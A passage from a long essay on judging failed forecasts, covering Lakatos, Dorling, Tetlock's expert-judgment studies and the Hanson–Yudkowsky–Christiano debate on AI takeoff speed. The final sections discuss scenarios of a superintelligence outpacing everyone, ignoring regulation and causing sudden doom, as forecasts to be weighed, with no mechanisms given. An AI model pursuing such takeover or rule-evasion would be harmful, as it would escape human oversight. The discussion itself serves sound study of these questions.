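These figures assume that rival theories can easily explain the event. When they can't, a failed prediction does much less to lower confidence in the main theory. Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory explained why the moon seemed to be speeding up, and astronomers considered this a great success. Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and the theory turned out to explain only part of the effect. Astronomers hardly worried, and correctly gave up the assumption that nothing, such as friction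 from the tides, was noticeably slowing the Earth's rotation. Dorling estimates that only about 2% of the probability they gave to Newton's rivals belonged to theories that would have predicted such an effect. If confidence again starts at 90% in Newton's theory and 60% in the assumption, the failed prediction lowers the first only to 89.7% and the second to about 0.3%.

Dorling thinks such rescues are usually irrational in the social sciences, where researchers can easily find a plausible rival theory that predicted the contrary result. Marx expected workers' living standards to fall, but they rose, as most other theories would have predicted. He also had to be nearly certain of the assumptions behind his forecast to predict a revolution from it, so blaming those assumptions afterwards greatly weakened his theory.

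A failed prediction can even raise the odds that a programme's core is true. Dorling's example is a Marxist who correctly predicts an unlikely revolution but gets the date wrong. Suppose the Marxist was 50% sure of the date. If the date was wrong, a revolution in the following decade had a 50% chance under the theory and a 5% chance under its rivals. A revolution in that decade then multiplies the odds on the theory by five (0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05). The odds don't rise until the revolution happens.

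Hartmann (2024), himself a Bayesian, doubts that these calculations would have impressed Lakatos, and recalls that Mayo named the exercise "Dorling's Homework Problem". The worry is that someone who knows which answer is wanted can work backwards to starting probabilities that produce it. Dorling replies that his conclusion about the moon holds even if the numbers change a lot. Even if astronomers had been 99% sure of their assumption about the Earth's rotation, confidence in Newton would have fallen only to 75%. That reply works when the rival theories predicted the observation equally badly. When one did better, the calculated confidence depends heavily on how sure people were of the assumption, as the two columns of the table show. The best protection is to record how sure people are of the assumption before the prediction can be checked.

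### How long to wait

Lakatos never said how long people may stick with a degenerating programme, and with good reason, because such programmes sometimes recover. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working with Lakatos's encouragement, concluded that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. Thirteen years later James Flynn published evidence that people scored much higher on IQ tests than their parents and grandparents had. Genes could not explain that change, so the environmental programme took the lead.

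Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and opponent, argued that this left Lakatos with two bad options. If scientists must abandon a degenerating programme, they will sometimes give up one that was about to recover. If they may continue as long as they like, the standard forbids nothing, and Lakatos agrees with Feyerabend's slogan, "anything goes". Lakatos answered that his job was to appraise programmes, not to tell scientists what to do. He asked only that people who stay with a failing programme admit how badly it is doing and keep the record public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dilemma as still unsolved.

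Dorling's arithmetic gives part of an answer. A scientist whose confidence in a programme's core has fallen from 90% to 19% can reasonably keep working on it, since a long shot may be worth some people's time, but they can't keep claiming 90%. So even without a deadline, the standard forbids unchanged confidence after repeated failures. It doesn't determine when a funder should stop paying or how long a government can wait, because those decisions also depend on what is at stake.

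### Cores that change

Larry Laudan objected in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that Lakatos paid too much attention to predictions. Scientists also work on conceptual problems, such as a contradiction within a theory or a conflict between two theories that both seem well supported. Many of Newton's contemporaries disliked the idea that the sun could pull on the Earth across empty space, an objection that didn't depend on a failed prediction. A programme that solves such a problem has improved even if it predicts nothing new.

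Lakatos criticised the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's work on probability for drifting from an important question, how facts support scientific theories, to technical puzzles about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Carnap's programme made no empirical predictions, but Lakatos could still fault it for increasingly solving problems of its own making. People can judge any theory of the future the same way, by asking whether its revisions answer the original question or only objections to the previous revision.

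Laudan also denied that programmes have a fixed core. He thought members of a scientific tradition replace its central claims a few at a time, so that after a century the tradition may share little with its founders' version. The search for Vulcan supports his view. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might weaken with distance slightly faster than Newton had said, with an exponent of 2.00000016 instead of 2. This would have explained Mercury's orbit, but it changed the law of gravity, which Lakatos placed in the hard core. Later work on the moon's orbit ruled it out.

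If a programme's core can change, its name is a poor guide to what its members believe, so it is better to compare dated versions of the programme. When someone replaces a central claim, the old version has lost and the new one starts its own track record, even if the same people hold it under the same name.

### Reading the same evidence differently

Samuel compares views about AI to a drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck. Thomas Kuhn had used the same picture to describe his disagreement with Popper in his opening essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970). Kuhn wrote that they saw different figures in the same lines, and he wondered how he could persuade Popper that what Popper called a duck could be seen as a rabbit.

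Kuhn argued that scientists doing ordinary research don't test their basic theory. They use it to set themselves puzzles, and when a scientist fails to solve one, people blame the scientist and not the theory. They question the theory itself only after serious or repeated failures by the best people in the field. If Kuhn is right, rivals may not agree about whether a programme has failed, since one side can regard a result as an unsolved puzzle when the other considers it a refutation.

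Lakatos accepted that observation depends on theory. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, for example, his critics could reasonably ask why they should trust a telescope, a new device that nobody fully understood. But Lakatos thought that Kuhn had made changes of theory look like religious conversions. He held that rival programmes nearly always exist side by side, and that people can compare their predictions.

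The 1919 eclipse shows how far such a comparison can go. Dorling describes how the astronomers at Sobral, in Brazil, got a result that supported Einstein from one telescope and a result that favoured Newton from another. They threw out the second result on the grounds that heat might have distorted that telescope's mirror, which would have shifted the measurements away from Einstein's figure and towards Newton's. Nobody could think of a similar fault that would have made the first telescope support Einstein by mistake. A Newtonian who suspected bias could have followed this argument and checked it, and a later study of the photographs supported it.

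Kuhn's objection has more force when the rivals have to interpret what happened. They can easily agree whether a planet is where a forecast put it, but they may never agree whether an AI "understood" a question or a year of progress was "smooth". Rivals can avoid some of these disputes by choosing a measurement beforehand, though they also have to agree that it measures what they are arguing about.

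### A programme about one event

It is doubtful whether a view about one future event, such as human extinction, can be a research programme. Astronomers can test the same laws on many comets, but humanity can go extinct only once. Lakatos thought it was a mistake to call a single theory scientific or unscientific, because only a series of theories shows whether people are learning anything. He also thought that a bare claim about particular events had little scientific interest. Even if every Briton had died of lung cancer between 1950 and 1960, that would have been only a curiosity unless somebody could connect being British with getting the disease.

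By this standard, the theories that lead people to conclude "AI will kill everyone" or "AI will change the world gradually" may be research programmes, but the conclusions themselves are not. A theory about how training shapes an AI's aims applies to every system that companies train, and a theory about how fast firms adopt technology applies to thousands of firms each year. Proponents can use either theory to make predictions now, then revise the theory and try again.

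Most such theories predict the future only under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Lakatos probably shared Popper's belief that nobody can foretell the broad course of history. A theory can still make a conditional prediction, such as Thomas Piketty's that inequality tends to grow under capitalism unless something unexpected happens or people decide to prevent it. Forecasts about AI often contain a similar condition, such as "unless developers deliberately slow down". This is legitimate if forecasters state the condition beforehand and say how anyone could tell whether it was met. If developers do slow down and no disaster follows, the outcome counts neither for nor against the forecast.

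A theory's successful predictions about today's AI also support its forecast about superintelligence only indirectly, because the forecast assumes that later systems will resemble earlier ones in the ways that matter. Suppose the theory has earned 90% confidence and the assumption deserves 50%. Together they justify only 45% confidence in the forecast, and more successes with today's systems can raise that to at most 50% unless they are also evidence for the assumption. Someone who infers that superintelligence will be safe because today's AI behaves well needs a similar assumption.

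Another difficulty is that Lakatos thought a new programme might need decades to make any progress, and people deciding what to do about AI may not have decades. They need to estimate the odds now and revise them as results come in. Lakatos's standard has also been tested mostly on physics. Like the other philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, he held that a good account of rationality must fit the history of science, and his best cases come from astronomy. Those cases are weaker evidence that the standard will work for forecasts of technology than that it works for physics.

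Above all, people who hold a view have to say which of their claims are core before they know which ones will fail. Hanson's mistaken forecast that uploaded brains would come first shows why. His view is badly damaged if uploading was part of its core. If uploading was an auxiliary assumption, his economic argument survives, but how much the mistake weakens it depends on how sure he was about uploading in 2008.

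## How experts explain away failed forecasts

Whether an excuse for a failed forecast is fair depends partly on how sure the forecaster was beforehand, which people seldom write down. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had hundreds of political experts record how sure they were of their forecasts, then asked them about the ones that failed. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005, new edition 2017) describes the project, which ran for almost twenty years.

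Tetlock began studying expert forecasts after watching American political advisers react to Mikhail Gorbachev's rise in the Soviet Union. Tetlock (2007) recalled in the talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* that liberals had been sure Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives had been sure the Soviet Union was permanent. Both explained away their wrong predictions. Tetlock called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", in which people draw the same lesson whatever happens.

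### Twenty years of forecasts

Tetlock recruited 284 experts and promised them anonymity. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* (Collins) reports that most had doctorates and that they averaged twelve years' experience. For each question, they divided ten points among three possible outcomes according to how likely they thought each was. The outcomes might be a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election, or a country's economy growing by less than 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or more than 3.25%. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions. The often-quoted figure of 82,000 probably counts the probability of each outcome separately.

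Tetlock scored the answers in two ways. Calibration measures whether the things a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination measures how well the forecaster separates what happens from what doesn't, ideally by giving 100% to events that happen and 0% to those that don't. A forecaster who always gives the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated without telling anyone which cases are more likely than others.

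Tetlock compared the experts with an imaginary chimp that gives each outcome a one-in-three chance, and they were barely more accurate. They did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but worse than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends, and much worse than more sophisticated statistical models. Experts were no more accurate in their own field than outside it.

Collins relays a fair objection from the economist Bryan Caplan. The questions were hard and the possible answers were set in advance, so experts got no credit for ruling out absurd outcomes, such as an economy growing by a million per cent. They also had nothing at stake in the survey. This makes their poor results less surprising, but it doesn't explain why they were so confident. The blog post *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* reports that in one set of forecasts, which included a 1988 question about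 whether the Soviet Union would still exist in 1993, experts who said they were at least 80% sure were right only 45% of the time.

The experts' style of thinking best predicted their accuracy. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. A hedgehog knows one big thing and applies it everywhere, while a fox knows many small things, distrusts grand theories and tolerates conflicting evidence. Most experts fell in between. Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination, and *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, another blog post about the book, lists scores on which hedgehogs came out slightly below the chimp. Whether experts leaned left or right made no significant difference. Famous experts did a little worse than obscure ones.

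Foxes have a weakness too. Tetlock asked some experts how likely Canada was to break up, then had them give a probability to each of the many ways it might or might not happen. The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 158% overall and 209% among foxes. Imagining a detailed story makes it seem more likely, and open-minded people are more willing to imagine it. Hedgehogs do better as a group than alone, because their extreme errors tend to cancel out. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', and it beat 95% of individual hedgehogs.

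### How far experts changed their minds

To test whether experts learned from their mistakes, Tetlock used their own estimates to calculate how much they should have changed their minds. Before the outcome, he asked experts how likely it was that their understanding of the situation was correct, and how likely the event was if they were right and if a rival view was right. Bayes' rule turns those answers into the confidence that each expert should have had afterwards.

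According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes revised their beliefs by about the same share of the amount Bayes' rule required whether their forecasts failed (59%) or succeeded (60%). Hedgehogs made only 19% of the required revision after failures, but 80% after successes. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

Suppose an expert is 75% sure of a view. An event has an 80% chance of happening if that view is correct and a 20% chance if the rival view is correct. The table applies Tetlock's averages to this case.

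| What happens | Confidence under Bayes' rule | Typical fox | Typical hedgehog |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast succeeds | 92% | 85% | 89% |
| The forecast fails | 43% | 56% | 69% |
| One forecast succeeds, then a similar one fails | 75% | 70% | 85% |

In the last row the two results cancel out, so the expert should end up as confident as before, but the hedgehog ends up ten points more confident. After enough mixed results, two hedgehogs with opposite views could both become nearly certain.

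Experts also misremembered what they had said. Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that you could have predicted it or did. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, list studies of it in fields including auditing, sport and public policy, and warn that it can distort negligence cases. Tetlock's experts recalled giving the actual outcomes higher probabilities than they had. An expert who gave an event a 20% chance but remembers saying 40% has much less to explain. The experts also recalled their rivals' forecasts as worse than they were. Hedgehogs made both errors more than foxes did.

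### Almost right, but never almost wrong

Tetlock's 1998 paper *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* reports two studies of how experts on world politics respond to close-call counterfactuals, which are claims that history nearly went another way. The experts denied that they had been almost wrong but claimed that they had been almost right.

In the first study, Tetlock asked experts to consider small changes that might have redirected history, and they tended to reject the ones that threatened their favourite theories. For example, someone who believes that nuclear weapons reliably keep the peace has a reason to deny that the Cuban missile crisis nearly ended in war. In the second study, by contrast, experts whose own forecasts had failed were keen on close calls, which meant that the outcome they predicted had nearly happened. Experts who liked simple explanations and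 firm conclusions, as hedgehogs do, showed both tendencies more strongly.

Either answer could be right in a particular case, since some wars really were close and others weren't. But luck should help forecasters about as often as it hurts them, so if many of the failures were nearly successes, many of the successes must have been nearly failures. Experts who had been right should have said "I was almost wrong" fairly often, and they hardly ever did. Collins notes that almost nobody asked Tetlock to forgive a rival's failed prediction as a near miss.

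### Seven defences

Tetlock identified seven "belief-system defences", arguments experts use to keep a view intact after a forecast fails. Hedgehogs relied on them more than foxes did, but each of these arguments is sometimes true.

**The conditions were not met.** Many forecasts have the form "if A happens, B will follow", so when B doesn't follow, the forecaster can say that A never happened. Someone who predicted that rapid market reforms would make Russia rich might say that the government never carried them out properly. This reply is sound if the forecaster said beforehand what "properly" meant and other people can check that Russia didn't do it, but worthless if the only evidence of improper reform is that Russia stayed poor. Forecasts that assume "all else equal" always leave this excuse open because, as Tetlock and colleagues point out, all else is never equal outside a laboratory.

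**An outside shock intervened.** The forecaster says the theory was working until something it didn't cover got in the way. Someone who expected peace between Israel and the Palestinians in the 1990s could blame the assassination of Yitzhak Rabin. They could support this by showing that events were on course before the shock, or that similar countries that escaped such a shock went the way the theory predicted. But a 95% forecast already implies that all possible shocks together have at most a 5% chance of spoiling the prediction.

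People make this excuse when they have to answer for a result. In *'I couldn't have known'*, Markman and Tetlock (2000) asked participants to make a stock investment whose outcome nobody could have foreseen. Those accountable for the decision were especially likely to say they couldn't have known and to deny responsibility. The excuse was true in this experiment, so you can't judge whether to believe an excuse from a person's motive for making it.

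Experts sometimes defend a failed forecast by saying that it almost came true. Some who had expected Soviet communism to survive said that the coup against Gorbachev in August 1991 could have saved it. This defence works only if the coup nearly succeeded and the plotters could then have held the country together. The coup collapsed within three days, and even a successful one might only have delayed the end. People who had expected Canada to break up had a better case after Quebec's voters rejected separation by 50.6% to 49.4% in 1995, because both sides accept a vote count as a measure of closeness. The narrow result also suggests that a 45% chance of separation was a better forecast than a 2% chance, even though separation lost.

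**Only the timing was off.** The same forecaster could say that Canada will still break up, just later. This is reasonable if the theory is about the direction of events, not their speed, and if there are signs of movement in that direction, such as growing support for separation. The forecaster also needs to set a new deadline. Some hedgehogs complained that Tetlock's questions covered too short a period to reveal the irreversible trends they saw. But their ideologies differed so much that most of them had to be wrong about the long run too.

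Forecasters who set no deadline can always say that their prediction hasn't come true yet. After the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates to zero in 2008, a group of conservative economists and pundits published an open letter warning of soaring inflation. It didn't come, and when Bloomberg contacted the signatories years later, none admitted a mistake, according to Macmillan Learning. US inflation did reach about 9% in 2022, after a pandemic and a war disrupted supplies and governments spent heavily. A signatory could claim to have been early, but almost any warning of inflation comes true eventually.

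**Politics is unpredictable.** Experts who use this defence say nobody could have foreseen the Soviet collapse, so failing to foresee it is no disgrace. That is fair if they gave each outcome about a one-in-three chance, but not if they gave one outcome 90%, because they were then claiming they could predict it. Collins describes forecasters who began the project believing they were good at forecasting and ended it sounding like radical sceptics. Evidence for the defence would be that nobody, including statistical models, did better than chance on similar questions. Anyone who uses it also has to become less sure of their current forecasts, since those are about the same unpredictable world.

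**It was the right mistake to make.** A Cold War hawk could say that overestimating the Soviet threat was safer than underestimating it. This can be a good defence of a policy, but not of a probability. If ignoring a real threat would do twenty times as much harm as preparing for an imaginary one, preparing is worthwhile whenever the threat is more than about 5% likely. So the hawk could have argued for preparing by putting the threat at 10%, without claiming 90%. In the same way, someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe can call for strong precautions without exaggerating the risk. Records from the time would show whether the forecaster was being deliberately cautious or believed the higher number. When Tetlock changed his scoring to forgive mistakes in the cautious direction, hedgehogs still scored worse than foxes.

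**An expert may say that a failed forecast was bad luck.** Forecasts made with 80% confidence should fail one time in five, so a single failure is weak evidence against the forecaster. Readers can check the excuse against the expert's other forecasts. If only five of ten independent 80% forecasts come true, bad luck is a poor explanation, because a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about once in thirty sets of ten. At 99% confidence, the excuse becomes implausible after fewer failures. Two independent forecasts at that level should both fail only once in ten thousand pairs.

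### The flying-saucer group

All these defences protect an existing belief. The most famous study of failed prediction makes the stronger claim that failure can lead believers to seek converts. People often cite it against anyone who predicts a catastrophe, but much of it now looks false.

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter and several paid observers joined her group, pretending to be believers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that the group had mostly avoided publicity beforehand. When no saucer came, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood, and the members began contacting newspapers. Festinger explained the change by cognitive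 dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts. He argued that the believers couldn't undo the failure, so they tried to ease their discomfort by persuading others.

Kelly (2025) went through Festinger's newly unsealed papers for *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* and found that the group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, had sent announcements to more than fifty editors and publishers, and a magazine printed them. Festinger and Schachter's own notes describe members "working, pounding, and forcing" to convert five visiting teenagers before the flood was due. *When Prophecy Fails* also treated similar events differently. It counted an early December meeting, in which Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a cemetery salesman, as part of a period of little recruiting, but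 used the hour and a half she spent with an air force sergeant on 18 December as an example of vigorous recruiting.

The researchers also helped cause what they were studying. Martin believed that Riecken, whom she called Brother Henry, had a special spiritual rank. On the night of the failure, Riecken mocked her first explanation and walked out. She wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after he came back and announced that his doubts were gone. Another observer invented messages from aliens.

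The group soon broke up. Martin kept teaching for decades under another name, but Kelly found no defence of the 1954 prophecy in the twenty-four volumes of her teachings that her followers compiled. Other researchers had already looked for the pattern elsewhere and not found it. A Pentecostal group did not start recruiting after the apocalypse it predicted did not happen, a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm, and Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less successfully after their predictions for particular dates failed.

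Kelly accepts some of the original account, including that the members acted for several days as if the prophecy had been basically right, and that Martin and the Laugheads never stopped believing in aliens. His claim that Martin "recanted" is weaker than it sounds. She told a magazine editor that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Both had dropped the prediction, but instead of admitting a mistake, they revised their account of what had been predicted, much as Tetlock's experts misremembered their own probabilities.

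One discredited case does not refute the whole theory of cognitive dissonance, which also rests on laboratory experiments, though some of those have been hard to replicate. *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (SocraticGadfly, 2025) quotes a report in The Debrief that not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the theory. A reader commenting on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* pointed out that, if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues made a prediction, saw it fail and then tried to persuade the world that it had come true, as they said believers do.

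The study is therefore poor evidence that people who predict a disaster become more fervent when it doesn't happen. Tetlock found that people mostly keep their confidence and find a reason why the forecast failed, which is less dramatic but much better supported.

### Five questions to ask about an excuse

Since each defence is sometimes correct, recognising one doesn't settle anything. These questions help to separate a fair reply from an ad hoc repair:

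1. Did the forecaster state the condition beforehand?
2. Does the forecaster allow opponents the same excuse?
3. Would the forecaster have mentioned it if the forecast had succeeded?
4. Does it lead to a new prediction with a date?
5. Did the forecaster's confidence fall at all?

An expert who was 90% sure in 1988 that the Soviet Union would still exist in 1993 might later say that the 1991 coup nearly saved it. The forecast contained no condition about coups. The remaining 10% was supposed to cover every way the forecast could turn out wrong, including a failed attempt by hard-liners to save the system.

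If the coup had succeeded and the Soviet Union had lasted until 1993, a colleague who had predicted its collapse would have said "I was almost right". To be even-handed, the expert would have to accept that and admit that their own success had been lucky. Tetlock's results suggest that few experts would have done either.

The excuse could still have led to a risky prediction that people would have learned from even when it failed. In 1992 the expert might have predicted that the communists would regain power in Russia by the end of 1996, since a system that nearly survived should still have strong support. That prediction would have failed, because the communist candidate lost the 1996 presidential election by about 54% to 40%.

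The most important question is whether the expert became less confident, because they should even if the excuse is true. Suppose the expert was 90% sure of a theory that gave the Soviet Union a 90% chance of surviving, and that a rival theory gave it a 50% chance. The collapse was five times as likely under the rival theory, so the expert's confidence should fall from 90% to about 64%. Now suppose that the coup really did come close to succeeding, and that a close call was twice as likely if the expert's theory was right. The expert's confidence should then rise to about 78%, still below the original 90%. *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* reports Tetlock's finding that forecasters with more reason to be surprised by events stayed nearly as confident in their understanding of politics as those with less.

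## Sudden or gradual takeoff: what Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano predicted

People who argue about AI takeoff have rarely written down their probabilities beforehand, which Tetlock required his experts to do. In early 2022, Yudkowsky and Christiano did record different odds that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils. The rest of the record is mostly essays and chat logs in which Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano described what they expected and then argued about whether it had happened.

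Hanson and Christiano both expect a gradual takeoff, but for different reasons, so a result can count against one's view but not the other's.

### Core claims and extra assumptions

Lakatos's distinction between a hard core and the assumptions around it fits all three men fairly well.

| | Core claim | Extra assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Broad ability takes a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts, so no single AI project can outgrow the rest of the world | The first AIs will be uploaded brains; human-level AI may be centuries away |
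| Yudkowsky | Intelligence has thresholds, and an AI that crosses one will shoot past people however smooth the earlier trend was | Which threshold matters; a small project gets there first; regulation keeps earlier AI from changing the economy much |
| Christiano | Before anyone builds an AI with an enormous effect, somebody will have built a slightly worse one with nearly as large an effect | Companies are already investing heavily in the right methods; the effects show up in economic output |

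None of them drew up such a list, but they have said enough to show roughly what it would contain. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds on the chat service Discord. Yudkowsky named several things that might set off a takeoff, joining them with "and/or". He also complained that when he sketches a concrete scenario, people treat it as if his whole worldview depended on it.

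Christiano also said what would make him doubt his view. If everything went wild as early as 2025, he said, some of the assumptions behind his growth forecast would have failed and he wouldn't put much stock in it. He would also move towards Yudkowsky's view if the world had spent $100 billion on AI research in total and then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky called so many of his assumptions optional that his core claim implies little that anyone could check before takeoff starts. Christiano's conditions specify a date and a sum of money, so other people can check whether he is entitled to use them.

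### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) republished their exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, where "foom" means a sudden takeoff. Hanson accepted that an economy run by AI could grow much faster than today's, but he doubted that one system could pull ahead of everybody else combined across the full range of work in the world economy.

Yudkowsky thought one system might gain a large lead over the others. Astral Codex Ten reports that he expected AI to go from human-like to vastly superintelligent in somewhere between a few hours and a few years, depending on when you start counting. Hanson expected many companies to build specialised components and sell them to each other, which would keep any one company's lead small.

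They also disagreed about where ability comes from. Hanson stressed content, meaning knowledge about particular subjects that people build up piece by piece. Yudkowsky stressed what Hanson called "architecture", the general design of the mind that does the learning. He pointed out that humans seem to have a better design than chimpanzees, and that it has made an enormous difference. Hanson answered that this was a one-time gain that came when humans became able to accumulate knowledge through culture.

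Most of Yudkowsky's case, though, was about an AI that improves itself, with each improvement making it better at finding the next. No AI of the following decade could do much of this, so the two men ended up arguing about what much weaker programs implied.

### AlphaGo Zero

The program they argued about most was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described in October 2017. It was simpler and stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Earlier versions learned from games between human experts, and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both, saw no human games, and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself.

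Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind discarded all of it and built a better player. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson, that kind of knowledge was supposed to stop AI from improving quickly. He also pointed out that one laboratory had moved far ahead without buying parts from a whole industry, and that in about two years Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to being far better than any human, without self-improvement.

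Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more general tool. Programmers already had many, such as sorting methods and linear regression, and each beats people at some tasks. He argued that most real problems still need complicated combinations of tools, and that we learn little from finding one more about whether a handful could run an economy. He said the best evidence would be the complexity of broadly capable systems once they exist.

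Both readings are somewhat suspect. Yudkowsky was giving Hanson's 2008 position from memory, as he acknowledged, and Tetlock's experts tended to remember their rivals' forecasts as worse than they were. Hanson was explaining what he had meant after seeing the result. But the 2008 question was about abilities as broad as the economy, and Hanson's position didn't rule out a superb Go program. It did make this particular program somewhat surprising, because if accumulated knowledge matters as much as he thought, it should have helped in a game that people had studied for so long.

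DeepMind's lead was brief. In May 2018 Facebook released ELF OpenGo, a program that used the same method and had won all fourteen of its games against four leading professionals. That is closer to the world Hanson described, in which one company's inventions soon spread to others.

Yudkowsky had not predicted AlphaGo either. He wrote that he lost money betting against the speed of its progress, "because reality held a more extreme position than I did". He later said that events from 2015 to 2020 as a whole had also been further from Hanson's view than his own was, on what he called the "Eliezer-Hanson axis", and that he had been wrong.

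A forecaster can be wrong in this way and still gain credibility relative to a rival. Suppose Hanson's view predicts a value of 0 on some scale and Yudkowsky's predicts 1, and the errors of both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is 2, that result was about 4.5 times as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Hanson's, though a prediction of 2 would have beaten both.

A single axis from sudden to gradual combines several disagreements. Fast progress in Go supports Yudkowsky on speed and on the value of good general methods, but not on self-improvement, which had been most of his argument, because DeepMind's engineers made the improvements.

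Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the jump in any case. In a follow-up discussion, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky tried to measure it. Go programs had gained roughly 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. AlphaGo Zero's successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, or sixteen years of progress in about five. Christiano allowed for better hardware and for self-play inflating ratings. He first estimated the jump at five or six years, then raised his estimate to about ten, which he agreed was "a lot bigger than 5".

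Christiano explained AlphaGo's jump in performance by saying that hardly anybody had been trying to build strong Go programs. Individual programmers had written the earlier ones, and then a large laboratory took an interest. He expects such jumps in neglected fields, not crowded ones. Yudkowsky suspected Christiano of picking his measure with hindsight, but Christiano's graph of progress in Go dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. His explanation came after AlphaGo, however, and would count for more if he had named Go beforehand as a field where he expected a jump. He said himself that he shouldn't get much credit for it.

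### Language models

Language models are a better test of the 2008 debate than Go, because they have some of the breadth Hanson was talking about. Yudkowsky also counted them as evidence for his side. In 2021 he told Christiano that Hanson's expectation of narrow, specialised AI had been "refuted", and gave GPT-3 as one of his reasons.

Yudkowsky has a strong case on design. One fairly simple kind of network, trained to predict text, can write code, translate and answer medical questions without a separate component built for each task. This counts against Hanson by the standard he proposed in 2017, which was the complexity of broad systems.

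Hanson was closer to right about content. Language models get their abilities from an immense amount of human writing, so they depend on the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without. Several companies also make models of similar ability, and no company has outgrown the rest of the world.

In 2017, Yudkowsky wrote that a defender of Hanson might fall back on the assumption that the real world contains many facts that people learn from each other but AI can't absorb quickly. He called this assumption "world-wrecking", because the world would end if it were false. He asked for it to go on the record and wanted everyone to watch for evidence against it. Language models are such evidence, because within months they take in much of what people have written, though they remain worse at things that nobody has written down.

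In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky was closer on how far a simple general method could go, and Hanson was closer on how much human knowledge it would need and how widely the ability would spread. Neither the self-improving AI that outpaces everyone else nor the gradual economic transformation has happened yet.

### Would a slightly worse AI change the world?

Christiano expects a gradual takeoff more because of competition than because of content. Even a slightly worse AI would be very valuable, so somebody would build it first. Yudkowsky denies that a slightly worse AI must have nearly as large an effect. He argues that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions, and that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but have not travelled 10% of the way to the Moon.

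Both men kept returning to the comparison with chimpanzees. Astral Codex Ten puts rough numbers on it. Humans and chimpanzees split about seven million years ago, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same share of AI's history since the 1950s would be about one year. If AI followed that path, it would go from chimpanzee level to human level too quickly for a four-year boom to come first.

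Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, so a simple change that would have made them good at it could go unused for a very long time. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales jump overnight, but only because the managers had ignored something obvious. AI companies, by contrast, are looking for whatever makes their products more useful, so they should find such changes early, while the products are still weak.

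Yudkowsky accepts that the two processes differ but replies that evolution still shows what is possible, since a modest change to an ape's brain produced a creature that could eventually build nuclear plants. If size alone were enough, he added in the discussion with Cotra, elephants or large dinosaurs should have developed such abilities first, because they would have needed relatively less extra food to support a bigger brain. Christiano thinks size explains most of the gap between chimpanzees and humans. He pointed out that brains have grown faster and faster in both primates and birds, which suggests a long acceleration rather than a single lucky step.

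Yudkowsky's best example of sudden progress outside biology is the atomic bomb, which Christiano regards as the most extreme case that is plausible. Even the bomb took years and tens of billions of today's dollars, in the country already spending the most on weapons. Christiano expects AI to resemble computers, cars and solar panels, which worked poorly at first and became important only after an industry had grown around them. I find no experiment in their exchanges that could settle which comparison is right.

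### The growth test

Christiano predicts that world output will double over four years, which implies growth of about 19% a year, before it first doubles within one year. He also expects it to double over eight years (about 9% a year) before it first doubles within two (about 41% a year).

Yudkowsky expects neither of the slower doublings. In his main scenario, growth stays at around 5% a year and then everybody dies within seconds. He thinks regulation will keep early AI from affecting output much, because governments already forbid many things that would make countries richer, such as building more houses. An AI that could design a vaccine in an hour wouldn't help when approval takes years. He expects everything to change at once only when there is a superintelligence that could ignore the rules.

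The two forecasts contradict each other, but only Christiano could comfortably collect on a bet between them. If output doubled in four years, he would have won and everyone would know it. "But you don't get to win until doom," he told Yudkowsky, who would win only when the world was about to end.

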